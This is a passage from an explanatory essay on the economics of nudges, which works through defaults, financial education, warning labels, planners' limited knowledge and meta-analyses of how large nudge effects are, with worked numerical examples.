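Bernheim applies the test strictly. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the shelf price included sales tax than when the shop added the tax at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistaken. Bernheim thinks they did not prove this, because their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten about it at the shelf, which would be a mistake, but neither choice need be mistaken if the label made them think about giving money to the government and they disliked the idea.

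Plott and Zeiler suspected that misunderstanding explained the gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations of mugs. If a planner could show that the woman was confused about the procedure as a seller, and she named a price of $3.12 once she understood it, the undecided range would shrink to that price. Without such evidence, the planner can't rule out either of her valuations.

The test can also support a nudge. Bernheim imagines a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10 per cent of his income without teaching him anything, so he would misunderstand his options with or without them. After a session with a neutral adviser, he understands his options and chooses to save 8 per cent, but says he would rather save 10 per cent than nothing. If the government can't afford advisers for everyone, the advertisements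 make him better off, judged by the preference he stated once he understood his options. An employer could test a default similarly by paying for a few representative recruits to see an adviser.

### Compound interest

Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used the misunderstanding test to find out whether financial education improves people's decisions. They asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, one with a simple description and one that they could not assess without understanding compound interest. Bernheim illustrates the idea with a promise of $24 in 15 days and an investment of $10 that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days. Apart from rounding, they pay the same:

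10 × 1.06¹⁵ = 23.97

Suppose Norman will pay up to $20 today for a promise of $24. He is also offered an investment that will grow to $24 with compound interest. If he adds 60 cents for each day instead of compounding, he will expect only $19 and, at the same ratio, value the investment at $15.83. The gap alone doesn't prove that he is confused, because the two descriptions might draw his attention to different things. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers discard the $15.83 and keep the $20 as his valuation.

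They can then measure how much the misunderstanding costs him. If the compound investment costs $18, he will refuse it and lose $2, since it is worth $20 to him. When every price in a given range is equally likely, his average loss is proportional to the square of the gap between his two valuations, because a wider gap makes a mistaken refusal more likely and, on average, more expensive.

The researchers taught some participants about compound interest. These participants came to understand it better and reported using what they had learned. They also changed their valuations of the compound investments in the direction that should correct for underestimating compound interest. But their decisions were no better overall, because the motivational parts of the lesson had changed their valuations indiscriminately.

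For example, suppose two people both value the simple investment at $20, but one values the compound investment at $16 and the other at $20. The squared gaps between each person's two valuations are 16 and 0. If a rousing lesson raises both people's valuations of the compound investment by $4, the squared gaps become 0 and 16, so the total loss is unchanged. A researcher who checked only whether the average valuation had risen would call the lesson a success.

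In 2021 Sugden argued that this experiment brings back the inner rational agent. He regards a final sum and a rate of return as two ways of describing the same investment, and investment firms use both. The researchers trust Norman's valuation when he hears the final sum but not when he hears the rate. Sugden thinks this makes sense only if Norman values investments by working out the payments and then discounting them, which untrained people may not do. He considers it elitist to treat people's everyday decisions as mistaken because they don't know the mathematics of economists' models.

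Bernheim had defended the method in a paper published the same year, arguing, as Sugden reports it, that it corrects only errors of fact and logic and assumes only that people care about how much they pay now and how much they receive later. Bernheim also suggested a way to check whether the two descriptions are on a par. Researchers could find out whether people told only the interest rate would pay to learn the final sum, and whether people told only the final sum would pay to learn the rate.

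Bernheim has the better argument when someone is wrong about how much money she will receive. Norman will be spending dollars, not percentages, so if he expects $19 and the investment will pay $24, he has a false belief, however he arrived at his valuation. Sugden accepts that correcting Norma's choice of box may be unobjectionable, and this case is similar. But failing a general test is weaker evidence of a false belief than giving the wrong figure for a particular investment, because someone could fail the test and still have a good idea of what that investment would pay.

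### People who choose alike under both defaults

An employer also wants to know how many of her recruits would rather be in the pension plan. In 2020 the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck published a method for estimating this. They start with the people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, and assume that these people choose what they prefer.

We can try the method on the company that Madrian and Shea studied. Suppose that the recruits hired before and after the change were otherwise alike and that nobody reacted against the default by doing the opposite. Then the membership figures at comparable lengths of service imply that 37 per cent of recruits would join under either default, and 14 per cent would stay out under either. The other 49 per cent would do whatever the default was. Among the recruits who choose consistently, the share who prefer to join is:

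37 / (37 + 14) = 73 per cent

The calculation uses only group totals, so nobody has to observe the same recruit under both defaults.

To extend the 73 per cent to everyone, the employer has to assume that people who follow the default would prefer to join as often as people who don't. This may be false, because people who sign up without being enrolled by default may care more about retirement or have more money to spare. Without the assumption, she knows only that the share of recruits who prefer to join is between 37 per cent (if no default-followers do) and 86 per cent (if all of them do). For half of all recruits to prefer joining, about 27 per cent of the default-followers would have to prefer it. That seems plausible, but she can't confirm it from these figures.

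Goldin and Reck show how to weaken the assumption by comparing people who are similar in ways researchers can observe. Suppose half of another firm's staff are well paid. Of these, 60 per cent join under either default, 10 per cent stay out under either and 30 per cent follow the default. Among the lower paid, the shares are 20, 20 and 60 per cent. Across the whole firm, 55 per cent of staff choose consistently and 40 per cent consistently join, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer to join is again 73 per cent. But the well paid are over-represented among consistent choosers, because fewer of them follow the default. The share of consistent choosers who prefer to join is 86 per cent among the well paid and 50 per cent among the lower paid, which averages 68 per cent across the two equal halves of the staff. The employer now has to assume only that default-followers have similar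 preferences to consistent choosers at the same level of pay.

A consistent choice can still be a mistake. A recruit who wrongly believes that she will lose all her savings if she changes jobs may stay out of the plan under both defaults, and by Bernheim's test the employer should discard her choice. People can also be consistent about one question and not about another. Some recruits would have joined anyway, but at a different contribution rate. The method would count them as consistent about joining, though the default still influenced how much they saved. And some people who follow the default may be like SuperReasoner in the cafeteria, with no preference either way for the method to estimate.

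### Valuing opportunity

Sugden would rather do without the search for true preferences. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) is addressed to citizens considering what they want from markets and governments, not to a planner considering what would be good for them. In his 2021 response to critics, Sugden gives the example of someone choosing a pension plan at 30. She doesn't know whether at 80 she will want to take a world cruise, pay for care or leave money to find homes for stray dogs. But she can already say, without predicting her preferences or making them consistent, that a larger pension would be better for her than a smaller one, because it would let her do more.

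Sugden counts a person as having more opportunity if she can still choose anything she could have chosen before, and something else as well. A woman who can choose between a mug and $5 has more opportunity than one who is given only one of them. Applying this criterion doesn't require knowing whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12 to her. If she takes the mug one day and the money the next, Sugden sees nothing that needs correcting. He thinks people who know their choices depend on context may still want public officials to respect those choices.

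This criterion doesn't rank two menus when each contains something the other lacks. Sugden has extended a related criterion for markets so that economists can compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide. But the criterion gives the employer no reason to prefer either default, because her recruits can join the plan or stay out whether or not she enrols them automatically. Apart from the trouble of filling in a form, their opportunities are the same. The criterion does count against making membership compulsory.

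According to *Preferences versus opportunities*, approaches based on preferences often lead to different policy judgements from those based on opportunity. Bernheim's work suggests that one reason to favour the preference-based approach is that people may not want more options. He describes a man on a diet who becomes irritated when he has to turn down tempting food. The man has more opportunity if he can choose between pasta and salad than if he can have only salad, but he may enjoy his lunch less. Sugden could reply that the man should be free to go to a restaurant that serves only salad, which is itself an opportunity. This reply works in a city, where he is likely to have that choice, but not in a town with one restaurant.

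The other reason is that people may misunderstand the options they gain. If a firm adds a health plan that costs more than an existing one whatever happens, its employees have more opportunity, and many may choose the new plan. Bernheim's test would count their choice as a mistake if they didn't realise what the plan cost and would otherwise have avoided it. Unlike the man on a diet, who might seek out a restaurant with a shorter menu, they can't be expected to seek out a firm with fewer plans, because they don't know they need one. Bernheim also argues for his and Rangel's approach on the grounds that economists have used it, explicitly or implicitly, in dozens of empirical studies.

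## What a planner must know about a mixed population

Suppose an employer knew that a third of her recruits wanted to join the pension plan but would never get round to it. Of the other two-thirds, some would join anyway, some have debts to clear first, and some would rather have the money now. Premise 4 of her argument for automatic enrolment was that a nudge moves those who err without much harm to the rest. To assess that premise, she needs to know something about everyone the default will affect.

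### When the gains outweigh the harm

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, made the case for asymmetric paternalism, the idea behind premise 4. One way to test a nudge against it is to ask whether

pB > (1 − p)C + k

Here p is the share of people who err, B is the average benefit to each of them, C is the average cost to everyone else, and k is the cost per person of running the nudge.

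Suppose 30 per cent of recruits stay out of the plan by mistake, and enrolment is worth $400 a year to each of them. The other 70 per cent lose an average of $10 each, mostly in the time it takes to read a letter and opt out, and the scheme costs $5 per recruit. The benefit per recruit is 0.3 × 400, or $120, and the cost is 0.7 × 10 + 5, or $12, so automatic enrolment easily passes a cost-benefit test.

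The employer next considers raising the default contribution from 6 to 15 per cent of pay. The 30 per cent of recruits who err would each gain another $100 a year. The other recruits would lose an average of $60 each, because many of them would keep the new default even though it is too high for them. Administration would add $5 per recruit. Averaged over all recruits, the benefit is $30 and the cost is $47, so the increase is not justified.

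Solving the inequality for p shows that a nudge is worthwhile only if the share of people making the mistake exceeds (C + k) / (B + C). For enrolment this threshold is about 4 per cent, so the employer needs only a rough idea of how many recruits are mistaken. For the higher contribution it is about 41 per cent, so she will do harm if she nudges because she thinks 45 per cent are mistaken when the true share is 30.

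A nudge can also pass this test without being asymmetric. If half the staff gain $400 each and the other half lose $300 each, the total rises, but the losers have a serious complaint. Camerer and his co-authors want C itself to be small. Grossmann (2026) points out in *Paternalism and Deliberation* that compulsory waiting periods don't meet this standard, because people who have already thought carefully have to wait too. A right to return a purchase within a week comes closer, since a buyer who is sure of her choice can ignore it.

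### Two drugs

The inequality treats B and C as known. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023, revised January 2026), Manski and Sheshinski ask how much a planner can work out when she doesn't know how people's preferences and errors are related. They assume, in her favour, that everyone has stable preferences but acts on them imperfectly, which many critics of nudging would dispute.

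In this framework, the planner calculates the harm from bad choices by multiplying the share of people who choose each option by what they lose by not choosing their best option, then adding up the results. A rare mistake can therefore do more harm than a common one. If 40 per cent of people make a $5 mistake, the average loss is $2 per person, but if 2 per cent make a $500 mistake, it is $10 per person.

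Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document errors than to measure how much harm those errors do. They cite an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another offers a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. People's choices changed greatly depending on how the programmes were described. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the average loses nothing by switching.

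Their most striking result comes from Manski's earlier work. Suppose a planner can order every patient to take drug A, order every patient to take drug B, or let patients choose. She knows from trials that A works for a share a of patients and B for a share b. If patients choose for themselves, the share who take a drug that works for them can lie anywhere between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a + b, 1)

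With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, that is anywhere from 0.2 to 1. To see how the range can be so wide, consider a population that fits both trials:

| Share of patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Works | Fails |
| 30% | Fails | Works |
| 20% | Works | Works |

When patients choose for themselves, all of them recover if each picks the right drug, but only the 20 per cent who can take either drug recover if everyone else picks the wrong one. The best mandate, ordering everyone to take A, cures 70 per cent. Free choice could therefore do much better or much worse than the mandate, and the planner can't tell which from the trials.

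The planner can't even tell from these figures whether this is the right table. B might work only for people whom A would also cure. Then 50 per cent of patients can take either drug, 20 per cent need A and nothing helps the remaining 30 per cent. Letting these patients choose would cure between 50 and 70 per cent of them, which is never more than the 70 per cent cured by ordering everyone to take A. The planner therefore has to know how patients' needs differ as well as how well they choose.

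Manski and Sheshinski show that if people's choices are unrelated to what suits them, the best mandate always does at least as well as free choice. But a little good judgement can reverse this. In the population in the table, suppose that some patients know which drug works for them and the rest toss a coin, recovering 60 per cent of the time. Free choice then beats ordering everyone to take A if more than a quarter of patients know which drug works for them, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, the recovery rate under the mandate.

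The size of a bias can also mislead a planner. Suppose doctors should treat a disease aggressively when its probability is above 30 per cent and keep the patient under observation when it is below. A doctor who believes the probability is 90 per cent when it is really 60 still gives the right treatment, while one who believes it is 35 per cent when it is really 25 gives the wrong treatment despite the smaller error. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that it matters how often people's beliefs fall on the wrong side of such a threshold, not how far they are from the truth.

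Most of these results concern mandates. Manski and Sheshinski doubt that anyone can evaluate nudges in the abstract, and they leave nudges aside after setting up the problem. But the rule of multiplying errors by the loss each one causes also applies to nudges. Suppose a leaflet persuades 10 per cent of the patients in the table to take A instead of B. The recovery rate rises by ten points if they all need A and falls by ten points if they all need B. A researcher who recorded only that more patients took A would report the same success in both cases. Goldin and Reck's method could help her estimate how many people prefer each option, but not how much each person would gain or lose.

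### Labels on cars and drinks

In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2022), Allcott, Cohen and colleagues studied which people a nudge affects. They argue that a nudge can shift average behaviour in the intended direction, which is how researchers usually judge success, while making people's choices worse overall.

Suppose half the buyers of a sugary drink never think about their health and value a pack at $2 more than it is worth to them. The other half are health-conscious and value it correctly. The government adds a warning label. The inattentive buyers don't notice it, but the health-conscious ones become anxious and undervalue the drink by $1. The table compares this label with one that has the same average effect but affects different buyers.

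| | Inattentive buyers' error | Health-conscious buyers' error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +$2 | $0 | $1.00 | 2.0 |
| Label worries the health-conscious | +$2 | −$1 | $0.50 | 2.5 |
| Label reaches the inattentive | +$1 | $0 | $0.50 | 0.5 |

The squared error measures the harm, as it did with Norman's investments. Averaged over buyers, it equals the square of the average error plus the variance, or spread, of the errors. A label that worries the health-conscious halves the average error, and sales fall as the government hoped. But the label also raises the variance from 1 to 2.25, so buyers as a whole are worse off.

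Allcott and his co-authors ran two experiments to see whether real labels do this. In one, 1,267 American car owners said how much more or less they would pay to lease a car that does 23 miles to the gallon than one that does 30. They had already said how far they drove, what they paid for fuel and what each car would be worth to them if fuel were free, so the researchers could calculate what each lease ought to be worth to them. On average, people overvalued the 23-mpg car by $135 a year. Its extra emissions did another $50 of damage to everyone else.

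Fuel-economy labels reduced what people would pay for the less fuel-efficient car by an average of $59 a year. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and was almost unrelated to how much a person had overvalued the car. If everyone had responded by the same $59, the labels would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car per year. The variation in responses reduced that by $4.43, leaving a net loss of seven cents, which is effectively zero. A researcher who looked only at the average effect would have reported a clear gain.

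In the other experiment, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks. The researchers estimated each person's bias from a nutrition quiz and from whether they thought they drank too many sugary drinks. By this estimate, people overvalued a sugary pack by $2.56, and drinking it added $1.22 to other people's health-care costs. Labels reduced what people would pay for a sugary pack by 43 cents on average, but had less effect on people with more bias. A graphic warning had barely a third as much effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much as on everyone else.

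The drink labels still did some good by the researchers' estimates, because the original error was so large and one-sided that almost any push against it helped. Putting their figures into their formula gives a gain of about ten cents a pack. That gain would disappear if the government already taxed the drinks at the ideal rate, because the tax would have corrected the average error and the label would only add to the spread. The calculation leaves out how people feel about the labels. The average participant would have paid about $2 to have a nutrition label on her drinks and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning.

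Neither experiment gives a firm figure for labels in shops. Participants in the car experiment didn't actually lease cars, and the estimates of bias for drinks rest on strong assumptions. Allcott and his co-authors don't expect their exact numbers to hold elsewhere. They have better grounds for the general point, because labels that moved demand in the right direction also increased the spread of errors in both experiments.

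A further difficulty for asymmetric paternalism is that people who never respond to a nudge may still feel its effects through the market. Suppose a concert hall has a fixed number of seats, and every fan overestimates by $20 how much she will enjoy the show. The mistake raises the price, but the seats still go to the people who will enjoy the show most. Now suppose a reminder corrects only half the fans. A corrected fan who would get $60 of enjoyment loses her seat to an uncorrected one who expects $70 but will get $50. The reminder has improved some people's judgement and worsened nobody's, as Camerer and his co-authors recommend, yet some seats now go to people who will enjoy the show less. Few markets have a fixed supply, but a milder version of the problem arises wherever a change in demand affects the price.

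### Biases that people have already dealt with

Rizzo and Whitman think that planners will rarely know enough to avoid such results. In the introduction to a 2009 article, quoted in Agoraphilia's *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), they compare the planner's difficulty to the one Friedrich Hayek saw in centrally planned economies. They concede that a planner with all the relevant information could make people better off by their own standards, but argue that a planner without it may well make people's decisions worse.

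*Escaping Paternalism*, as quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism: Making Rational Fools* (Hands, 2021), argues that a planner has to know people's true preferences, how strong their biases are, how far they have already corrected for them, how the biases offset one another, and how people will change their behaviour in response to her policy.

Self-correction is easy to overlook because it leaves the bias in place. Suppose a woman wants to save 10 per cent of her pay, knows that she would save only 4 unaided, and has set up a bank transfer that brings her to 9. A planner who corrects for present bias by adding 6 per cent by default will take her to 15. Some evidence suggests that people learn about their own weaknesses. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, cite a study of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that many people take out repeatedly. Only the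 least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow again. The others predicted it correctly on average, so they would learn nothing from a warning that they will probably borrow again.

Biases can also cancel each other out. Suppose a man has a 4 per cent chance of a burglary each year. He thinks it is 2 per cent, but he gives small probabilities twice their proper weight, so he buys about the right amount of insurance. If an official tells him the true figure, he will act as though the chance were 8 per cent and buy too much. Hands connects this with a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. According to the theorem, removing only some of the obstacles to the best outcome may leave us further from it.

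Adjustments that people make elsewhere are even harder to observe. A customer who takes fruit because it is at the front of the cafeteria may feel that she has earned a chocolate bar at four o'clock, and the cafeteria director will not know. Hands adds that people who save more spend less, which in a recession could put others out of work.

Economists normally avoid many of these questions by relying on the prices people pay. Hands points out that a planner who believes people's choices are mistaken has given up this evidence and has to replace it.

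Sunstein has replied to part of this argument in *The New York Review of Books*, where he argued that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the people choosing, who are often too optimistic about their own risks. That is true of smoking and probably of burglary. But probabilities are only one item on Rizzo and Whitman's list, and the insured man shows that knowing them accurately doesn't always lead to better choices. Sunstein has also defended behavioural policy against the Hayekian objection more generally. Rizzo and Whitman answer in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics* that generalisations will not settle the matter and that both sides have to examine particular policies in detail.

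They are surely right about that, but their list describes what a planner would need to know to find the best possible policy. She may need to know much less to tell that a particular nudge is better than nothing. Given the earlier figures for automatic enrolment, she could be wrong by a factor of seven about how many recruits are mistaken and still do good. Ignorance matters most when the gains and losses are similar in size, or when something she has overlooked, such as an offsetting bias, could turn a gain into a loss.

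### Firms that respond

Planners also have to predict what firms will do. In a September 2026 paper, Balzer and Young model a monopolist who sells to people with limited self-control. Suppose a lender offers a loan with low minimum payments and the freedom to repay early. Customers who don't foresee their own behaviour sign up expecting to repay early, then make only the minimum payments and run up interest. Customers can avoid this by making the effort to think the contract through, and they are more likely to do so when a mistake would cost them more. Harsher terms therefore earn the lender more from each unwary customer but reduce the number of unwary customers.

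In this model, a nudge that helps some people repay early always benefits consumers if the number of unwary customers is fixed, but it may not if customers can learn. Suppose that, of 100 borrowers whom the nudge doesn't help, 60 remain unwary when the terms cost an unwary borrower $30. The lender then makes an extra 60 × $30, or $1,800. If the terms cost $50, only 30 remain unwary and the lender makes an extra $1,500, so it prefers the milder terms.

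Now the government introduces reminders. The borrowers who respond to them repay early, so they get the generous terms that the lender had offered only as bait. The lender has to redesign its contracts, which cuts its extra profit from each unwary borrower by, say, $20. The milder terms now bring in 60 × $10, or $600, and the harsher ones 30 × $30, or $900. The lender switches to the harsher terms because it now loses less profit on each borrower who becomes wary. Another 30 borrowers avoid being exploited, but only by spending time and effort worth between $30 and $50 each.

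In one of Balzer and Young's own examples, the loss to each unwary consumer jumps by about 41 per cent once the nudge works on roughly 37 per cent of the population. Consumers as a whole become worse off at that point, but their overall welfare starts to rise again if the nudge works on more people. Balzer and Young show that stronger nudges always reduce exploitation if they cut the lender's gain from harsher terms by a larger proportion than they cut its profit from each unwary customer. This condition failed in the example of the 100 borrowers because the reminders reduced the profit but left the gain from harsher terms at $20.

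Nobody has yet measured how often this theoretical possibility occurs. The model is most relevant to products like credit and subscriptions, where a seller writes the contract and profits when customers misjudge themselves. An employer who enrols her staff in a low-cost pension has no such motive, though the company that manages the fund might.

### What people impose on others

Manski and Sheshinski recommend that economists treat the planner, like the population, as having limited knowledge and reasoning. Few economists had studied how such planners behave until Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, put ordinary people in the planner's role.

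Each planner in their experiment decided which of three options to make available to another participant. Every option combined a payment that day with a payment half a year later, and the options that paid more that day paid less in total. One menu offered nothing now and 15 later, 2 now and 9 later, or 4 now and 2 later. Planners could send advice and mark options they disapproved of, so they could express an opinion without removing an option. Even so, 15 per cent withheld the option of 2 now and 9 later, and 31 per cent withheld 4 now and 2 later, generally believing that they were helping.

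The planners seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, whether or not immediate temptation caused it. When the researchers postponed all the payments, so that no option offered money at once, the planners became slightly stricter. They should have relaxed the restrictions if they had meant them as a remedy for present bias, which is how behavioural economists would most naturally defend them.

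The researchers then compared what planners imposed on others with what they chose for themselves. Planners who were patient in their own choices imposed more patience, as if their own ideals were right for everybody. If planners had instead been removing options they wished they could resist, those who chose impatiently for themselves would have been the strictest. Planners also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. As a result, patient and impatient planners expected their restrictions to affect about the same number of people, although the patient planners had imposed much stricter ones.

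The planners were less strict with someone who said she was content with being impatient than with someone who was unhappy about it. In an earlier experiment by Grossmann, planners intervened less when the other person knew more about the options. Better information about the people affected may therefore make planners more tolerant as well as more accurate.

These participants were not officials, and they removed options, which a nudger would not do. But voters, managers and junior officials make many real paternalistic decisions, and planners in the experiment who restricted others more also tended to support stricter real policies. Light drinkers, for instance, were keener than heavy drinkers on raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring jurisdiction. Ambuehl and his co-authors also cite research showing that professional financial advisers steer clients towards the investments they choose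 themselves. An employer who has always saved 15 per cent of her pay should perhaps doubt her feeling that her recruits would want to save as much.

In a survey of the American public, Grossmann tested whether planners who can use a gentle method rely less on harsh ones. Each planner made rules for someone who could open up to 25 boxes and win $20 for each, but would lose everything if one they opened contained a hidden "curveball". Planners could limit how many boxes the person opened, and some could also make the person wait a day before deciding.

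Planners believed that a day to think would make people more cautious, which most planners wanted. But those who imposed the wait set the same limits as those who did not, so they used the wait in addition to the limits. Each planner's rules had only a small chance of being applied to a real person, so planners may not have thought very hard about them. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that nudges will replace restrictions.

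### Ignorance and the status quo

A defender of nudges can point out that whoever set up the existing arrangement also lacked this knowledge. An employer who leaves recruits out of the pension plan until they fill in a form has not measured their biases, allowed for how they correct themselves or predicted how fund managers will respond. It is hard to see why she would need all the knowledge on Rizzo and Whitman's list to enrol recruits by default, but none of it to leave them out.

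Manski and Sheshinski's range supports this reply. If free choice could cure anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of patients, a planner's ignorance gives her no more reason to let them choose than to order them all to take drug A. Manski and Sheshinski want economists to stop claiming to have found the best policy and instead study how a planner should decide with only part of the knowledge she needs. They don't conclude that governments should leave people alone.

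One advantage of the existing arrangement is that people have had time to adapt to it. The woman with the bank transfer designed her own remedy to fit the old pension rules, and a new default would disrupt it. That is a good reason to be careful about changing the terms for existing staff, but it hardly applies to new staff.

Sunstein adds that nudges guard against the planner's mistakes, because people may have good reasons to reject a nudge and remain free to do so. This is an advantage over the mandates that Manski and Sheshinski mostly study. It protects people who know what they want and take the trouble to say so, but it does much less for the half of recruits at the company Madrian and Shea studied who would apparently have stayed with any default, and whose wishes an employer knows least about.

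The planner can learn more about new recruits with a simple experiment. Suppose she asks them all whether they want to join the plan, then enrols a random half automatically and leaves the other half to sign up. If the default raises membership by 50 percentage points among those who said yes and by 5 points among those who said no, it is mostly helping people do what they already intended. If it raises membership by 30 points in both groups, it is also enrolling many people who said they would rather stay out.

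## What nudges achieve when measured

An employer who runs that experiment will learn which recruits' choices her default changes, but she still has to defend premise 5, that the gain exceeds the cost. Researchers have tested hundreds of nudges, nearly always by measuring behaviour, and few have measured whether people gained.

### The average effect

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, this effect lifts the average person above two-thirds of the comparison group. The paper also found moderate publication bias, meaning studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

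Publication bias arises when journals favour statistically significant results. It makes the small studies they print report larger effects than the big ones, because a small study has to find a large effect to reach significance. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought this pattern was severe in the data. They re-estimated the average effect with several models of the possible bias, giving most weight to the models that predicted the data best. The average fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got 0.01.

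Maier and colleagues' title is stronger than some of their results. Across all nudges, the data fitted an average effect of zero and a non-zero one about equally well, and the most precise results favoured a non-zero average by about three to one. For nudges that provide information, the corrected average was zero, and the data favoured zero by 34 to one. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the corrected average was 0.12 or 0.23, depending on which results Maier and colleagues included, and the evidence was inconclusive.

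Simonsohn and his colleagues at Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies. One of the 447 results comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when portions were larger, with an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces this figure to the way the researchers measured eating. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, so the scores hardly varied, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation produces a huge effect. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It is also doubtful whether a bigger helping is a nudge. A planner can't learn what larger portions or a reminder letter would do from the average of their effects.

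Replication Index also questions the corrections. Both assume that the true effects of different nudges are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91 per cent of the results are positive, an average near zero would then mean that many nudges backfired and researchers did not publish those results. That is possible, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. In the corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction still have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

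Those last two figures are little use to a planner with an untested nudge, because she doesn't know whether hers is one that works. They are more useful if she can run a trial first and drop the nudge if it fails. Maier and his co-authors accepted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation among studies is an important issue, and their original letter had already said that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

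### Trials that governments ran

Researchers who can see every trial don't have to guess what went unpublished. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyses 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which apply behavioural research to government services. Nudges in the units' trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8 per cent. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or a third.

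"RCTs to Scale" attributes about 70 per cent of the gap between the effects of nudges in academic journals and in trials run by nudge units to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a quarter of people reply to a letter, and a researcher sends 200 people a new wording and another 200 the old one. The difference will be statistically significant only if it is about 9 points or more. If the true effect is 1.4 points and only significant results are published, readers will see an effect more than six times too large. With 20,000 people in each group, a difference of less than one point would be significant.

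Removing 70 per cent of the gap would bring the academic average down to about 3.6 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges, including their topics and the psychology they relied on.

Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that again found a small positive average effect, indistinguishable from zero after correction. The nudge units' results are better evidence because DellaVigna and Linos had the results of every trial, so they did not need to allow for missing studies. These results suggest that the nudges governments choose to try work on average, though their effects are much smaller than those reported in journals. An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having, because if a department rewords a letter to a million people, another 14,000 will do what it asks, at almost no extra cost.

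### Savings after people change jobs

Automatic enrolment clearly gets people into pension plans. The effect at the company Madrian and Shea studied was far too large for publication bias to explain. But higher enrolment does not guarantee that people will have more money in old age, which is the purpose of a pension plan, and many of them will change jobs several times before then.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The method suggested by early studies, which used first-year contributions and assumed that 85 per cent of employees would accept the increases, gave a rise in saving of 2.6 per cent of income, or $1,300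 a year for someone earning $50,000. The full estimate was 0.6 per cent, or $300 a year for the same person.

Part of the early gain disappeared because employees hired under the old rules raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. At 21 firms, an average of 43 per cent accepted the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. Few people had dropped out of Save More Tomorrow, but its members had chosen to join.

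Job changes caused much of the remaining loss. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 42 per cent of new employees leave within two years. Someone whose contributions have risen from 3 to 5 per cent may start again at 3 per cent with her next employer. If she leaves early, she may also forfeit some of her employer's contributions. Employees who left withdrew 42 per cent of their pension balances in cash. In a model by Choi, Laibson and two co-authors, present bias explains both the initial success and the later loss, because the impatience that makes a default effective also leads people to spend the money once they can reach it.

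Nine firms are a small sample, and their employees refused automatic increases unusually often. When Choi and colleagues assumed the higher acceptance rates found in Vanguard's plans, the combined effect of automatic enrolment and automatic increases rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income. This is still well below what the early calculations implied.

A smaller addition to savings isn't always a smaller benefit. A woman who loses her job and cashes in her pension may need the rent now more than she will need the money at 70, in which case the pension has served as an emergency fund. But the 0.6 per cent figure includes only money in the pension plan. An employee who borrows on a credit card to make up for lower take-home pay has gained less than her pension balance shows. Derby, Mackie and Mortenson looked for one such offset, a cut in the retirement contributions of employees' spouses,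 and did not find it.

### The price rise that would do the same

Whether an effect is small depends on what else a government could do. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices in five markets. They then calculated how far the price would have to change to have the same effect as the average nudge:

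equivalent price change = average effect of nudges / price elasticity

The price elasticity is the percentage by which people change their consumption when the price changes by 1 per cent. Nudges reduce household electricity use by an average of 4.75 per cent. Most of them are letters comparing a household with its neighbours, displays of current use or tips for saving energy. The elasticity is 0.45, so the equivalent price change is:

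4.75 / 0.45 = 10.6 per cent

The table gives the published figures, which differ slightly from this sort of division because of rounding.

| Market | Average effect of nudges | Elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 0.45 | 11% rise |
| Water | 6.53% less use | 0.38 | 17% rise |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less demand | 0.49 | 28% rise |
| Alcohol | 19.10% less consumption | 0.57 | 34% rise |
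| Flu vaccination | 34.79% more vaccinations | 0.33 | 104% subsidy |

Rodemeier told the journalist Tim Harford that it would be hard to tell the public that electricity prices will go up by 11 per cent (*Nudge or tax?*, 2026). A government unwilling to announce such an increase can still send out letters.

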